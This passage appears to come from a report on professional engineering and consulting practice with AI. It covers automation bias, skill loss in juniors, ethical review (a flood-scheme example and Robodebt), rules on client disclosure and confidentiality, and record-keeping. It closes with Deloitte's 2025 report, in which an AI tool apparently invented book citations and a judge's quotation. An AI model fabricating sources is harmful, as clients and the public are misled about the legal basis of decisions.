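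No experiment appears to have tested a limit on how much work one person reviews. The closest evidence is from pathology, where experts under time pressure switched from right to wrong about as often as they did without it, but their estimates were further from the truth. That is a modest argument for a limit. A better one is probably that the same reviewers have to check 100 reports. The firm could start by recording how long each review takes. If an engineer approved a 60-page report in nine minutes, she can't have read it properly, whoever is to blame for her schedule.

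Some remedies involve changing the AI system. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested AI that gives clinicians no advice when it is unsure. This reduced the harm from automation bias overall, but clinicians missed more conditions that were present (false negatives). If an agent comments on nine connections and omits the tenth, an engineer could similarly assume the tenth is sound, so the agent should list it as unchecked.

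*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that adding explanations to AI advice does not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increases trust in wrong advice. The persuasion study recommends checking facts outside the chat and having a second AI system criticise the first. The second system helps only if it doesn't make the same errors as the first.

### Training juniors and keeping skills in use

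All these remedies depend on a reviewer who can recognise a wrong answer. Engineers usually gain that ability as juniors, by doing tasks that firms now give to AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (2026) calls this the "AI apprenticeship paradox", because the workers AI helps most are often the ones who used to learn from those tasks.

Juniors seem to have the most reason to rely on AI and the least chance of catching its mistakes. On the BCG product tasks, consultants who had scored in the lower half on the first test improved by 31%, and those in the upper half by 11%. Among the radiologists, the least experienced were the most easily misled. These are different groups, though, and a low-scoring consultant isn't necessarily a junior one.

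The ACEC Research Institute's *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026), a study for American engineering firms, found that several engineering leaders share Rustell's worry about how young engineers will learn judgement. One public infrastructure owner worried less about inaccuracies than about losing the expertise needed to spot them. The institute interviewed 21 people chosen for their experience with AI, so the study shows what informed people fear but doesn't measure any loss of skill.

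Nobody yet knows how much skill experienced professionals lose when they stop doing the work. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* calls how relying on AI affects unaided ability the most important open question in its field, with early evidence pointing both ways. The evidence on beginners is a little firmer. Shakiba (2026), in *When AI Can Build It, What Should We Assess?*, cites a study in which AI help greatly improved students' results on programming tasks but not their understanding of the code.

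Shakiba redesigned an engineering course at the University of Sydney around this problem. The 87 students could give AI much of the production work, including writing code, but had to make the design decisions, inspect the changes and explain their choices in weekly meetings. They also sat a supervised exam without AI, which was worth 30% of the course mark, and had to score at least 30% on it to pass the course. One lesson was that software can easily collect more evidence of what students did, but staff still have to interpret it. The course is a sensible model for firms to copy, but the paper describes a first trial without a comparison group, so it does not prove that the method works.

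An engineering firm could do something similar with the footbridge beside the school. The junior engineer would calculate the largest bending moment by hand before opening the agent's structural model, then explain any difference to a senior engineer. For her first few bridges, she would also build the model herself. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* recommends this order, in which people understand the basics of a task before they use AI to speed it up. The senior engineer's time is essential, as Engineer A in NSPE's Case 24-2 found after a mentor retired.

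Experienced engineers could also do some jobs without AI, perhaps one in ten, in rotation. No experiment appears to have tested this either, and nobody knows whether one in ten is enough. The firm could at least track how accurately each engineer works unaided from year to year. These jobs would take longer, and a client on a fixed fee is unlikely to pay for the extra hours, so the firm would probably have to treat them as a training cost.

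## Ethical review of AI-assisted decisions

An AI-assisted analysis that passes every technical check still needs an ethical review, because the problem may lie in what someone asked the AI system to do. An engineer's skill at spotting technical errors, such as a wrong support in a structural model, won't help much in finding that kind of problem.

### Choosing between two flood schemes

Suppose a council can afford only one of two flood schemes that cost the same. Scheme A protects 200 homes worth $1 million each, and scheme B protects 600 homes worth $250,000 each. Each area has a 2% chance of flooding in any year, and a flood does damage equal to 30% of each home's value. The council's engineer tells an AI agent to pick the scheme that minimises property loss.

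Scheme A avoids an average loss of 200 × $1,000,000 × 0.30 × 0.02 = $1.2 million a year. Scheme B avoids 600 × $250,000 × 0.30 × 0.02 = $0.9 million. The agent picks A, and a technical check would find no error in the arithmetic. But B protects three times as many homes. The engineer chose property loss as the objective and so, perhaps without noticing, made one $1,000,000 home count as much as four $250,000 homes.

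Other objectives give other answers from the same inputs:

| Objective | Scheme A | Scheme B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid property loss | $1.2 million a year | $0.9 million a year | A |
| Keep homes from flooding | 4 homes a year on average | 12 homes a year on average | B |
| Avoid property loss, counting each dollar four times in B's area | $1.2 million a year | $3.6 million a year | B |

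In the last row, a dollar counts four times as much for someone whose home is worth a quarter as much. People can reasonably disagree about the factor of four, but B ranks above A once a dollar lost in B's area counts for a third more than a dollar lost in A's.

Property loss also does not include deaths. If 2.5 people live in each home, B protects 1,000 more people than A. Suppose the council values each death avoided at $10 million. B then makes up the $0.3 million annual shortfall if a flood would kill 1.5 of every 1,000 residents, since 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.0015 × $10 million = $0.3 million. Nobody asked the agent how deadly a flood would be, although the answer could reverse its choice.

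Whichever scheme the council builds, households in the other area keep their 2% yearly risk. Over 30 years, that gives them a 45% chance of at least one flood (1 − 0.98³⁰). The agent also compared only the two schemes it received. It might be better to raise the lowest homes in both areas, or to build a smaller version of B and spend the rest on flood warnings for A.

### Eight fictional cases

Plevris and Hosamo wrote eight fictional cases about AI in structural engineering. Most end badly for the sake of the story, so they can't be used to estimate how often such outcomes occur. They still help distinguish several ways an analysis can fail people.

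The case most like the flood schemes involves a city in an earthquake zone that uses AI to rank buildings for strengthening. The system gives weight to economic impact, so it ranks offices, shopping malls and luxury flats first and old housing in poor districts far down the list. An earthquake then brings down several of the old homes and kills people.

In another city, the system underestimates the risk on the outskirts because its developers trained it mostly on data from high-rise buildings in the centre. An earthquake badly damages a bridge and a small hospital on the outskirts. A better objective would not have fixed this, because the training data included too little about the places that needed help. A reviewer therefore has to examine the objective and the data separately.

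A third story is about how much risk to accept on other people's behalf. An AI system proposes less reinforcing steel for a coastal tower. The design meets the code, but Alex, a senior engineer, thinks it leaves too little margin for the local soil and wind. His managers press him to approve it, arguing that the savings could make the homes more affordable, and he reluctantly signs. Affordability is a decent aim, but nobody asks the future residents whether they would accept the risk.

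In another fictional case, a city's AI system recommends a new low-carbon composite for a transport hub. Engineers doubt that it will last in a humid climate, but the managers skip the longer tests. Five years later, load-bearing parts are deteriorating. The characters treat the decision as a choice between using the material and rejecting it, and nobody suggests trying it first in parts that carry no load.

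The remaining four cases are mostly about technical checks or security. AI systems misjudge the damage to a bridge and to buildings after an earthquake, another recommends undersized cables and cannot explain why, and a thief steals data on a bridge's weak points. These cases also raise ethical issues, since in two of them somebody had pointed out the problem and others went ahead anyway.

Plevris and Hosamo recommend optimising for several objectives at once, adding ethical constraints and keeping people in charge, though they admit that fairness is hard to express as a formula. Optimising for several objectives would help the council see the trade-off between A and B, but somebody would still have to choose between them. Setting a constraint, such as a maximum flood risk for any household, also involves a value judgement.

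### What the engineer must reveal, and who should choose

The engineer could write that "AI analysis shows scheme A delivers the greatest benefit". She could defend that sentence if someone challenged it, but the councillors would not know that she had already made a moral choice for them. Her report should instead include:

- the objective she gave the AI system, who chose it, and the results under other reasonable objectives;
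- how many people each scheme protects, and what she doesn't know about them, such as how many rent, lack insurance or could not leave quickly;
- the risk that remains for the households left out, over 30 years as well as per year;
- the options she did not examine, and why.

She can also recommend a scheme, provided she separates her engineering reasons from her opinion about fairness.

The choice between the schemes should stay with the council. There is a case for letting the engineer decide, since she understands the schemes best and her duty to the public outranks her duty to the client. But her training equips her to predict how deep the water will get, not to judge whether a poorer family's loss should count for more. If she changed the objective to favour B without telling the council, she would take the choice away from it just as surely as if she recommended A without disclosing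 the objective behind it.

The client has a better claim to decide what gets protected when it is paying to protect its own property. A developer who builds a flood wall for her warehouses may choose which ones to protect, as long as she follows the law and doesn't push water onto her neighbours. The flood schemes use public money and leave other people at risk, so paying the engineer's fee doesn't give anyone the right to decide who goes unprotected.

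The choice should therefore belong to a public authority that hears from both areas and gives its reasons in public. Here the council is both the client and the authority, but the official who manages the engineer's contract is neither, and should not settle the objective alone. Councillors can choose badly, and may pick A because the owners of expensive homes are better organised, but voters can at least remove them, which they can't do to an engineer or a piece of software. The engineer should keep one power, which is to refuse to sign an unsafe scheme.

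### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used simple arithmetic rather than AI, but it is probably the best-documented case of professionals failing to stop a harmful automated system. It began in 2015 as a way to recover overpaid welfare benefits. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the Department of Human Services took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared the result with the income the person had reported for each fortnight. If the person could not disprove a difference, the department demanded money back.

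Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Her yearly income is 13 × A$2,000 = A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. Although she owes nothing, the system would infer from this correct average that she had hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits.

The department had good evidence of this problem before the scheme started. A Royal Commission, a powerful form of public inquiry, later examined the scheme. According to the *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (Attorney-General's Department, 2023), the department's own analysis in 2014 showed that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from those calculated manually. A lawyer in a second department, Social Services, also advised that such debts might not be consistent with the law. Officials responded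 by removing the mention of averaging from the cabinet proposal, which told ministers that the way the government assessed income would not change.

The New Daily (2023) reports that more than A$750 million was wrongfully recovered from 381,000 people and that the later settlement was A$1.2 billion. Some people with alleged debts died by suicide, and neither department responded with a systematic review.

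Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, was one of several people who tried to raise concerns. She went to her supervisor, a help desk and her director, and early in 2017 she emailed the head of the department. The Northern Daily Leader reports that she alleged the agency was in effect "stealing" from its customers. The head of the department testified that she had not read everything Taylor sent and had referred it to the relevant line area rather than to the lawyers.

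The lawyers did not stop the scheme either. An acting head of the department asked for legal advice in January 2017, but the Royal Commission found that his superior, after returning, told officials to stop working on the advice. It also inferred that the chief counsel did not recommend independent advice because she knew senior executives did not want it. Officials misled an investigation by the Ombudsman, who handles complaints against the government and who concluded in April 2017 that the scheme was operating lawfully. The scheme continued until the Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that parts of the averaging process were unlawful.

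In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two of the six people the Royal Commission had referred to it had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had misled officials preparing the cabinet proposal, and the other had misled the Ombudsman. It found that the other four, including the head of the department, the chief counsel and the minister, Scott Morrison, had not. Corruption is a narrower question than whether someone did the job properly. According to AAP, Morrison responded that ministers must be able to rely on advice, "especially on matters of technical expertise". He was defending himself, and the Royal Commission thought he should have asked why the legal advice had changed, but he was right that the people who write advice have a duty to make it reliable.

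### The consultants' undelivered report

In February 2017 the department hired PwC, a large consulting firm, to review how the scheme worked. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's account shows how a client can shape a review without giving an improper order. Most of PwC's team worked in the department's offices, near the deputy secretary responsible for the scheme, who supervised the project closely. In March an official wrote that she mainly wanted to know "how we can increase revenue while minimising outlays" in the coming weeks. Like the council's engineer, the consultants had been given an objective that left out the people affected by the decision.

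In April the deputy secretary repeatedly asked for changes to PwC's slides for the minister's office. Late one evening she suggested that the slides state clearly that an online system was still the right approach, if that was PwC's view. PwC agreed 13 minutes later. On 28 April one of its partners raised the right question, but inside the firm, when he asked a colleague how far they were "selling the message" of the deputy secretary rather than presenting their own analysis.

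PwC completed a 106-page report, but the department never received it, and neither organisation has a written record of why. The department still paid the second of two invoices, each for A$469,622.45 including tax. According to The New Daily (2023), the commissioner said a PwC partner's evidence at the Royal Commission's hearing challenged credulity. The New Daily also reports that the department had told the firm a presentation was enough.

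In the Department of Social Services' *Questions without notice on the Royal Commission into Robodebt*, a minister calls the draft report a missed chance to stop Robodebt. He cites the Royal Commission's view that the draft was damning despite its neutral language, and an error rate of at least 27%. Delivering the draft would have put those problems on record, but it might not have stopped the scheme. Its executive summary called the overall intent "sound" and recommended a redesign, with interim improvements so that the department could continue. None of the seven findings that the National Anti-Corruption Commission quotes from the summary addressed whether the scheme was lawful.

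### Six questions, in order

Robodebt had plenty of reviewers, but for years none of them had all the facts, independence from the people running the scheme, and the power to stop it. A workable ethical review has to provide for all of these. It could use the following questions, starting with the ones that are cheapest to act on early:

| Question | Who asks | When | Power to stop the work |
|---|---|---|---|
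| 1. Who chose the objective, and whom does it favour? | The engineer or lead consultant | Before the AI system starts | She does not start until the decision-maker confirms the objective in writing |
| 2. Who could lose, and do the data cover them? | She does, with front-line staff and people from the affected groups | Before the main run | She withholds results for any group the data do not cover |
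| 3. How much risk remains, and who accepted it? | An independent reviewer if the risk is high, otherwise a colleague | After the first results | The reviewer can pause the work |
| 4. Which options did nobody examine? | The same reviewer | Before anyone writes a recommendation | The reviewer can send the analysis back |
| 5. Is the proposal lawful, and does the decision-maker know everything that matters? | A lawyer and the reviewer, writing directly to the decision-maker | Before the decision | The decision waits for both documents |
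| 6. Should it go ahead, and what would make us stop it later? | The decision-maker, and the professional who signs | At the decision and on fixed dates afterwards | The decision-maker can suspend it, and the professional can refuse to sign |

Several of these steps follow recommendations from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023). It called for officials to document their assumptions and data sources, record which vulnerable groups a programme might affect, and consult advocacy groups and front-line staff. Taylor could have quickly answered the second question if anyone designing the scheme had asked her. The Commission also called for a clear way for people to challenge automated decisions, and for independent experts to be able to examine the rules and algorithms.

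The Royal Commission also recommended that departments either finish draft legal advice within three months or document why they decided not to. Consulting contracts should have the same rule. Under it, a named person would have had to take responsibility for the decision to leave PwC's report undelivered, though the department could still have rejected the report's criticisms.

For a small job, such as choosing a car park's drainage layout, the engineer can probably go through the questions with a colleague in 15 minutes. High-risk work needs a reviewer from outside the project. British Columbia's regulator already requires independent review of high-risk engineering work, and the same threshold would make sense for ethical review. The reviewer should see the original instructions to the AI system as well as its report, and should decide herself whom to interview. Someone other than the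 project's manager should appoint her, and she should not be hoping for the next contract. PwC, for example, received an order for a second phase of work in late May 2017, while it was finishing its report on the first.

The reviewer should have strong but limited power to pause the work. On the flood schemes, she might pause the project because nobody had consulted the residents of B's area. The full council could then restart it, but only if it published her objection and its own reasons for going ahead. This would prevent a manager from hiding her findings without giving an unelected reviewer the final say on a question of fairness. The council's vote does not oblige any engineer to seal a scheme that is physically unsafe.

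### When someone overrules the engineer

If the council has read everything and chooses A, the engineer may think this unfair, but the council has not overruled her engineering judgement, and she can carry on or leave. However, if her calculations show that A's flood wall would push water into 40 homes downstream, and a council official tells her to leave this out because a grant deadline is close, she has a duty to escalate.

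An engineer in North Carolina must then warn her employer, the client, the contractor or other affected parties, and the regulatory agencies of the possible consequences (Evans, 2026, *Rules of Professional Conduct*).

The engineer should first write down the danger, the evidence for it and what would remove it, and send this to the official with a date for a reply. If that fails, she should go to her firm's senior engineer and to someone above the official. She should refuse to seal the design while the danger remains, but the council might find another engineer who will seal it, so she should then notify the authorities as well. If there is time, she should take legal advice beforehand on what she may disclose. If the wall is already up and heavy rain is due tomorrow, she should call the emergency authorities first and write the memo afterwards.

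Doing all this may lose her the client, a promotion or her job, and she may have to pay for a lawyer. Colleagues whose work depends on the same client may blame her. If she succeeds, the wall never causes a flood, so nobody can see what she prevented, and she may look as if she overreacted. Alex's decision to sign is easy to criticise, but many engineers with a mortgage would probably have done the same.

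A binding rule makes escalation somewhat easier, because the engineer can tell her manager that as a licensed engineer she has no choice. Most management consultants have no such rule. Engineers do report one another. According to Evans's figures, other engineers were the source of 21% of the North Carolina board's engineering cases, compared with 47% from the public. But those cases include all sorts of complaints, and nobody can count the engineers who kept quiet.

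Firms can take some of the burden off the individual. They can name a senior person outside the project to receive concerns, pay for independent legal advice, and write contracts that let them withdraw and still be paid for completed work. They can also send the warning in the firm's name, since a client can ask for a different engineer more easily than it can punish a whole firm.

### Does ethical review change decisions?

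Many practitioners would object that ethical review adds delay and paperwork and that clients will do what they were going to do anyway. Robodebt is good evidence for their view. When a lawyer objected in 2014, officials changed the wording of the proposal and kept the averaging. The Ombudsman's investigation cleared the scheme, which was probably worse than no investigation, since officials could then cite it. PwC's review cost about A$939,000 including tax, and the client never received the report.

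But some interventions did have an effect. After heavy public criticism, the department paused the online system in January 2017, and the minister later had staff complete a manual step before the system used averaging to calculate a debt, but these changes left the central fault in place. The Solicitor-General's advice in 2019 had much more effect, because the government could hardly continue once its own senior legal adviser had found the process unlawful. That advice seems to have had more effect because of the reviewer's authority and access to the facts, rather than the amount of paperwork.

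This is one scandal, and people study scandals because the checks failed. A review that stopped a bad scheme would leave much less of a record. No experiment appears to have compared similar engineering or consulting projects with and without an ethical review, so nobody knows how often a review changes a decision. The National Anti-Corruption Commission expects the reforms that followed the Royal Commission to be enough to prevent similar corruption. That expectation is reasonable but has not yet been properly tested.

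Delaying scheme A means about $100,000 in expected flood damage each month, and delaying scheme B about $75,000. A three-month review at the end of the project would therefore be hard to justify if it only produced a checklist. Asking about the objective at the start takes very little time, and an AI agent can rerun the comparison under five objectives in the time it takes to arrange a meeting. AI speeds up this part of ethical review, but it can't save much time on talking to residents.

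A firm should also record each time a review changes an objective, adds missing people to the data, brings in a new option or stops the work, so it can tell whether its reviews have any effect. If 50 reviews in a row change nothing, the chance that a review changes anything is probably below 6%. The firm should then give its reviewers more information and power, or stop doing reviews for that kind of work.

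## Disclosure, confidentiality and records

When an engineer uploads a client's drawings to an online AI service, she shares them with another company. She therefore has to settle questions of confidentiality before the AI system produces anything.

### Permission before the upload

In Case 24-2, Engineer A entered a client's information into AI software without asking the client. NSPE's Board of Ethical Review called this "tantamount to placing the Client's private information in the public domain". NSPE's code forbids engineers from revealing a client's information without prior consent, so the Board faulted Engineer A for the upload even though the report was sound.

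The Board's conclusion holds despite its loose wording, because the supplier of an online service is still an outsider. The Board called the software open-source, which normally means that anyone can read and copy the code. An engineer can run an open-source model on her own firm's computers and reveal nothing to anyone. The Board probably had a public online service in mind, but even then "public domain" is an exaggeration, because suppliers don't normally publish what their customers type. However, Engineers and Geoscientists BC warns that a supplier may gain access to confidential information or even own it, and may train its model on the data, which could then reach other users.

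The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors declined to write a new opinion on AI because it thought its existing rules were adequate. But it reminded licence holders that protecting a client's data means knowing how the AI software uses and stores that data.

The Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS), whose members' work includes valuing property, inspecting buildings and managing construction costs, has a stricter rule. Its AI standard, *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (Pullinger and Rowlands, 2025), has bound members worldwide since 9 March 2026. Before a firm uploads private and confidential data, it must get express written consent from "affected stakeholders" and take reasonable steps to satisfy itself that the risk is acceptable.

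RICS's *Client information note* mentions only the client's consent, but "affected stakeholders" can include other people. Suppose a council hires a surveyor to inspect 80 flats, and the files list tenants' names and disabilities. The council can agree to have its own drawings uploaded, but it probably can't consent for the tenants. The surveyor could ask all 80 households or, more simply, remove their details first. Removing names works less well for engineering data, since anyone who knows the area could recognise a footbridge from a photograph, and a dam's drawings may be sensitive even without names.

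The ACEC Research Institute's interviewees generally recommended business AI services that protect a firm's data over unrestricted public ones. According to RICS's member guidance, *Responsible use of AI*, insurers increasingly require the business versions. A business contract reduces the risk to confidentiality but doesn't replace the client's permission. A useful request for permission would name the service and the files, and explain where the supplier stores the files, how long it keeps them, who can read them and whether it trains AI on them.

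### Rules on telling the client

| Body | Must the professional tell the client about AI? |
|---|---|
| APEGA (Alberta) | No specific rule. Engineers treat AI results like those from other software, but should advise clients about emerging technologies |
| Engineers and Geoscientists BC | No explicit rule. Engineers should consider sharing the risks with the client |
| NSPE (United States) | Not unless the contract requires it. Engineers should consider it when AI plays a significant role |
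| PEGNL (Newfoundland and Labrador) | Yes, where AI materially influences a deliverable |
| RICS (surveyors worldwide) | Yes, in writing and in advance, where AI has a material impact on the service |

The North Carolina guidelines and the NCEES statement call for records but set no duty to tell clients.

NSPE's Board contradicted itself in Case 24-2 on whether engineers must disclose their use of AI. In its discussion, it reasoned that AI had "fundamentally shaped" both documents, "warranting disclosure" under the code's rule on giving credit for engineering work. In its conclusion, it compared AI to other design software and found no professional or ethical obligation to disclose it unless the contract requires it. An engineer can reasonably follow the conclusion, since it answers the question the Board had set itself. The argument about credit was also weak, because that rule protects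 people whose work someone else might claim, and failing to credit software does not harm it. The Board's better reason for disclosure, in the same discussion, was that telling the client early could have prevented misunderstandings and strengthened trust.

Even under this conclusion, an engineer has to answer truthfully if the client asks whether AI wrote the introduction, because the code also forbids deceptive acts.

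PEGNL requires engineers to inform clients when AI influences a project's outcomes, timeline or costs, "ensuring informed consent". This should mean telling clients beforehand, since they can hardly consent to something that has already happened. PEGNL also wants every professional document that involved AI to include traceable references to the tools, their data and the checks. Read literally, this would cover a report in which AI only corrected punctuation, which is hard to reconcile with the "materially influences" test elsewhere in the guideline.

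RICS has the most detailed rules. Under the standard, the documents that govern the client relationship must set out:

- when the firm will use AI, and in which parts of the service;
- how far the firm's professional indemnity insurance covers it, if that information is available;
- how the client can contest the use of AI, and seek redress if it has harmed them;
- how the client can opt out, "if at all".

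The last phrase lets a firm offer no opt-out, as long as it says so clearly. On request, the firm must also explain in writing what type of system it used, how the system works and what its limitations are, what the firm investigated before using it, how it manages the risks, and what it decided about the reliability of the output. Pullinger and Rowlands expect judges, as well as RICS's own disciplinary panels, to take RICS standards into account.

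A surveyor who decides that an AI output is not fit for its purpose must tell the client in writing and give reasons. Taken literally, this requirement goes too far, because an agent may produce a dozen faulty drafts before a good one, and clients don't want written notice of each. It makes more sense to apply the rule to outputs that the firm had planned to rely on.

A contract can impose duties that professional rules do not. The ACEC Research Institute found that most of the clients it interviewed cared more about accountability than about whether a firm used AI, but a couple of interviewees had noticed some infrastructure owners adding clauses on AI disclosure, approval and acceptable use. A management consultant without a licence may have no duty to disclose AI use unless her contract requires it.

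### Should clients be told?

The main argument for disclosure is that it lets the client judge the basis of the findings. A council that knows an AI agent read the dimensions from old drawings can send someone to measure the bridge, pay for an independent check, or mention that it replaced a girder ten years ago. The client in Case 24-2 found the missing safety features without being told that AI had been used, but a less expert client might not have.

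One argument against disclosing AI use is that engineers don't usually ask permission to use a spreadsheet or a finite element program, and APEGA tells them to treat AI results no differently. If most software includes AI, a notice that a firm uses it soon becomes as uninformative as a notice that the firm uses computers. A client may also distrust sound work, or demand a lower fee, only because the work is labelled as AI-assisted.

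AI is only partly comparable to ordinary software. Engineers often name the analysis program in a calculation report, and a client who sees the name can assume that an engineer chose the supports and loads. With an AI agent, that assumption may be false. This is a good reason to tell the client which choices AI made, rather than give a general notice that the firm "may use AI". In *Basis for Conclusions* (2025), RICS's response to consultation on its draft standard, the RICS expert group similarly rejected general wording in terms and conditions as inappropriate where AI has a material impact.

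A more serious objection is that firms may use a notice to shift responsibility. Compare two versions:

- "This report contains AI-generated content, which the client should verify before relying on it."
- "An AI agent built the structural model from your drawings. I checked its supports, dimensions and loads, recalculated the main bending moment by hand, and take responsibility for the results."

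A disclaimer leaves the client to do work that they are paying the engineer to do. Some respondents to the consultation wanted clear disclaimers to be enough, but the expert group called such disclaimers "wholly inappropriate". It reasoned that the firm owes human judgement to every client, including those who accept a disclaimer.

Disclosure also takes time. Of those who responded, 61% thought the draft standard's expectations were realistic. Objections included the burden of paperwork on small firms, and the most common estimate of the time needed to comply was three to six months. Only 71 people and organisations took part, all by choice, so these figures don't represent surveyors in general. They do suggest that a disclosure rule needs a threshold to exclude trivial uses.

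### A criterion for material influence

PEGNL does not define "materially influences". RICS considers whether an output can influence the service and what kind of influence it has, and gives the example of an AI summary that a surveyor relies on when writing a report. It treats room bookings as incidental but says that a customer chatbot or AI-written emails to clients may be material, and it leaves the final decision to its disciplinary tribunal. The expert group accepted the vagueness because regulators need flexibility, but an engineer has to decide whether AI will materially influence her work before she starts it.

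A more usable criterion is that AI use is material if the system contributes something the professional has not worked out herself, and a mistake in that contribution could change what the client or anyone else does. Checking the output afterwards does not make the use immaterial. If it did, every firm could avoid disclosure by claiming it had checked.

**Editing a report.** An engineer writes her report on the footbridge and has an AI system correct the grammar, with every change marked. The system contributes no engineering, so she needn't disclose its use. Engineers and Geoscientists BC similarly thinks that help with grammar or paragraph structure may need no documentation if a professional reviews the text. But if she asks for a one-page summary for councillors, the system might leave out her condition that no more than 100 people may cross at once. Here the system selects what the councillors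 will read, and a mistake could put people at risk. That use is material, even though both tasks might be recorded as "writing assistance".

**Searching for documents.** A consultant has an AI system pick 30 relevant files out of 4,000, then reads the 30 and writes the whole report herself. Her use of AI is material because the client may make the wrong decision if the system missed a file that contradicts her conclusion. A test based on how much text AI wrote would not require her to disclose it. RICS also treats AI use as material when a system recommends which part of a building to inspect for a fault.

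Suppose an engineer calculates a beam by hand and asks an AI system to look for errors, and it finds none. If a colleague still checks the whole calculation independently, the AI check is not material, because a mistake by the AI system should change nothing. But if she cancels the colleague's check because of the AI system's answer, the AI check is material, because a mistake could let a weak beam through. She should then tell the client who or what checked the calculation.

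The criterion handles these cases reasonably well, but it has two weaknesses. First, an engineer may not know which functions of a product use AI, since RICS points out that suppliers often call a product "AI-powered" without specifying them. She then has to ask the supplier, and tell the client if she can't find out. Second, without the word "AI", the criterion would also cover much ordinary software, which is a fair point for APEGA's side. In a few years, when clients expect AI in every analysis, a separate rule for it may be unnecessary, though the client would still need to know which choices a professional made and which she only checked.

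### What to keep, and for how long

Engineers and Geoscientists BC requires engineers who use AI to generate results or make design decisions to document the work as fully as if they had done the research or calculations themselves. They must keep the records for at least 10 years after the project ends or, if a document is used in continuing work, at least 10 years after it goes out of use. For example, a firm that uses a footbridge calculation for inspections until 2050 must keep the record until at least 2060.

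North Carolina expects comprehensive records, whereas people in the ACEC Research Institute's study generally preferred to document engineering judgement rather than every AI interaction. *Advice Note to the Engineering Community in an era of AI* (Cortis, Edman and colleagues, 2026), written for the European engineering federation Engineers Europe, recommends documenting AI use particularly where it influences technical decisions. A firm can satisfy all of them by having its software save the files and instructions automatically, so that the engineer writes only the part that needs judgement.

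The record below is an invented example for the footbridge beside the school.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Calculation | Bending moment at the middle of each girder, to decide whether the bridge can carry a crowd |
| Tool and version | Name and version of the agent, the language model and the analysis program; run on 2 March |
| Inputs | Drawing 14, revision C: span 20 metres, width 2 metres, two girders on bearings. Engineer's loads: crowd of 5 kilonewtons per square metre, bridge weight of 6 kilonewtons per metre |
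| Instructions | Full text saved. Take dimensions and supports from drawing 14, use only the loads given, stop if anything is missing |
| Outputs | Model A: moment 133 kilonewton-metres, total load 320 kilonewtons. Model file, results and log saved |
| Tests | Total load by hand: 320, agrees. Moment by hand, before opening model A: 400, disagrees. Model A clamps the girder ends, but the drawing shows bearings |
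| Changes made | Engineer replaced the clamps with bearings and reran the model as model B, which gives 400. No other changes |
| Reviewer and decision | Name, licence number and date. "Reject model A. Accept model B for bending in the girders, not for the welds. The drawing is old, so I visited on 5 March and confirmed that the bearings still rotate" |

The last entry covers most of what RICS asks for in a written decision on reliability. In that decision, a named surveyor accepts responsibility for using an output. She must list her assumptions and concerns, explain whether anything could reduce those concerns, and conclude whether the output is fit for its purpose. Naming a person also means someone can explain the decision later. RICS doesn't expect a decision on each output in a large batch, such as a consultant's 40,000 consultation responses, but it requires random samples at regular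 intervals. One record could then cover the batch and include the sample results.

### What an investigator could reconstruct

Suppose one of the girders sags badly six years later. With this record, an investigator can trace where the mistake entered. If the steel on site is thinner than drawing 14 shows, the input was wrong and the agent copied it correctly. If the repair drawings use a moment of 133, somebody took the figure from model A after the engineer had rejected it. If both the drawing and model B are right, the investigator can look for a later change, such as a heavier deck. With only the final report, she would see one number and have to guess the cause.

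She could also rerun model B in the analysis program without any AI, if the program still exists. In case it doesn't, the firm should keep a readable copy of the inputs and results as well as the model file. She probably couldn't reproduce the agent's run, because its output can vary and the supplier may have changed or withdrawn the AI model. An engineer therefore has to save an agent's output when she gets it, whereas she can often recreate lost output from conventional software using the input file.

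The log may show that the agent clamped the girder ends but not why. The engineer also wrote up the tests and the decision herself, so unless the firm's system automatically recorded the time, an investigator has only her word that she did the hand calculation first. That is a good reason to save the calculation as a separate file before opening the agent's results.

Keeping records of an AI analysis can conflict with confidentiality, since the instructions and inputs contain the client's data. A client may want everything deleted when the job ends, while the engineer's regulator may require her to keep the record for a decade. The contract should require the AI supplier to delete its copies on a fixed date and allow the firm to keep its own in secure storage. The firm needs to export the agent's log before that date, or the supplier will delete the firm's evidence along with the client's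 data.

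## Failures of review in consulting reports

Failures of review normally stay inside a consulting firm, but outsiders can detect one when a report cites invented references, because anyone can look them up. The best-documented case is Deloitte Australia's 2025 report on the Targeted Compliance Framework, the system that automates penalties for Australian jobseekers who miss required tasks.

### The commission and two uses of AI

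The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte in December 2024, for about A$440,000, to compare the system's code with the legislation and policy behind it. Deloitte delivered a Statement of Assurance dated 18 June 2025 and a 237-page Final Report dated 4 July. Its main conclusion, as ACOSS's *Remove payment suspensions now after damning Deloitte report* (2025) summarises it, was that it could not give assurance that the framework operated lawfully.

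The consultants used AI in two ways, which Deloitte described in a letter of 2 September 2025 that the Department of Finance (2025) later released. The first was a set of ChatGPT-based tools that ran on the employment department's cloud account and helped to analyse the code. The employment department had agreed to this use after assessing a proposal that set out the risks.

The second use came at the end, when the team turned to ChatGPT and an in-house tool, MyAssist, for what Deloitte called "publishing related tasks". One was to shorten an existing summary of Deanna Amato's court case against the government, a leading case on Robodebt. The other was to "complete and format citations" according to a style guide. Completing citations is riskier than correcting grammar, because a language model may invent missing details.

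### How an outsider found the errors

Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed that the report cited a book by Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the same university. He had never heard of the book, and its title seemed outside her field. In an Associated Press story carried by Newsday (2025), he said he instantly knew it was "either hallucinated by AI or the world's best kept secret". He found up to 20 errors and alerted the media.

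A journalist's query of 22 August, included in correspondence released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025), lists two nonexistent books attributed to Crawford, one of which Deloitte had cited on five pages. It also lists a law journal article that appears not to exist and a real article by Terry Carney cited under a false title. Rudge considered it more serious that the report, which was effectively an audit of whether the department was obeying the law, contained an invented quotation from a judge.

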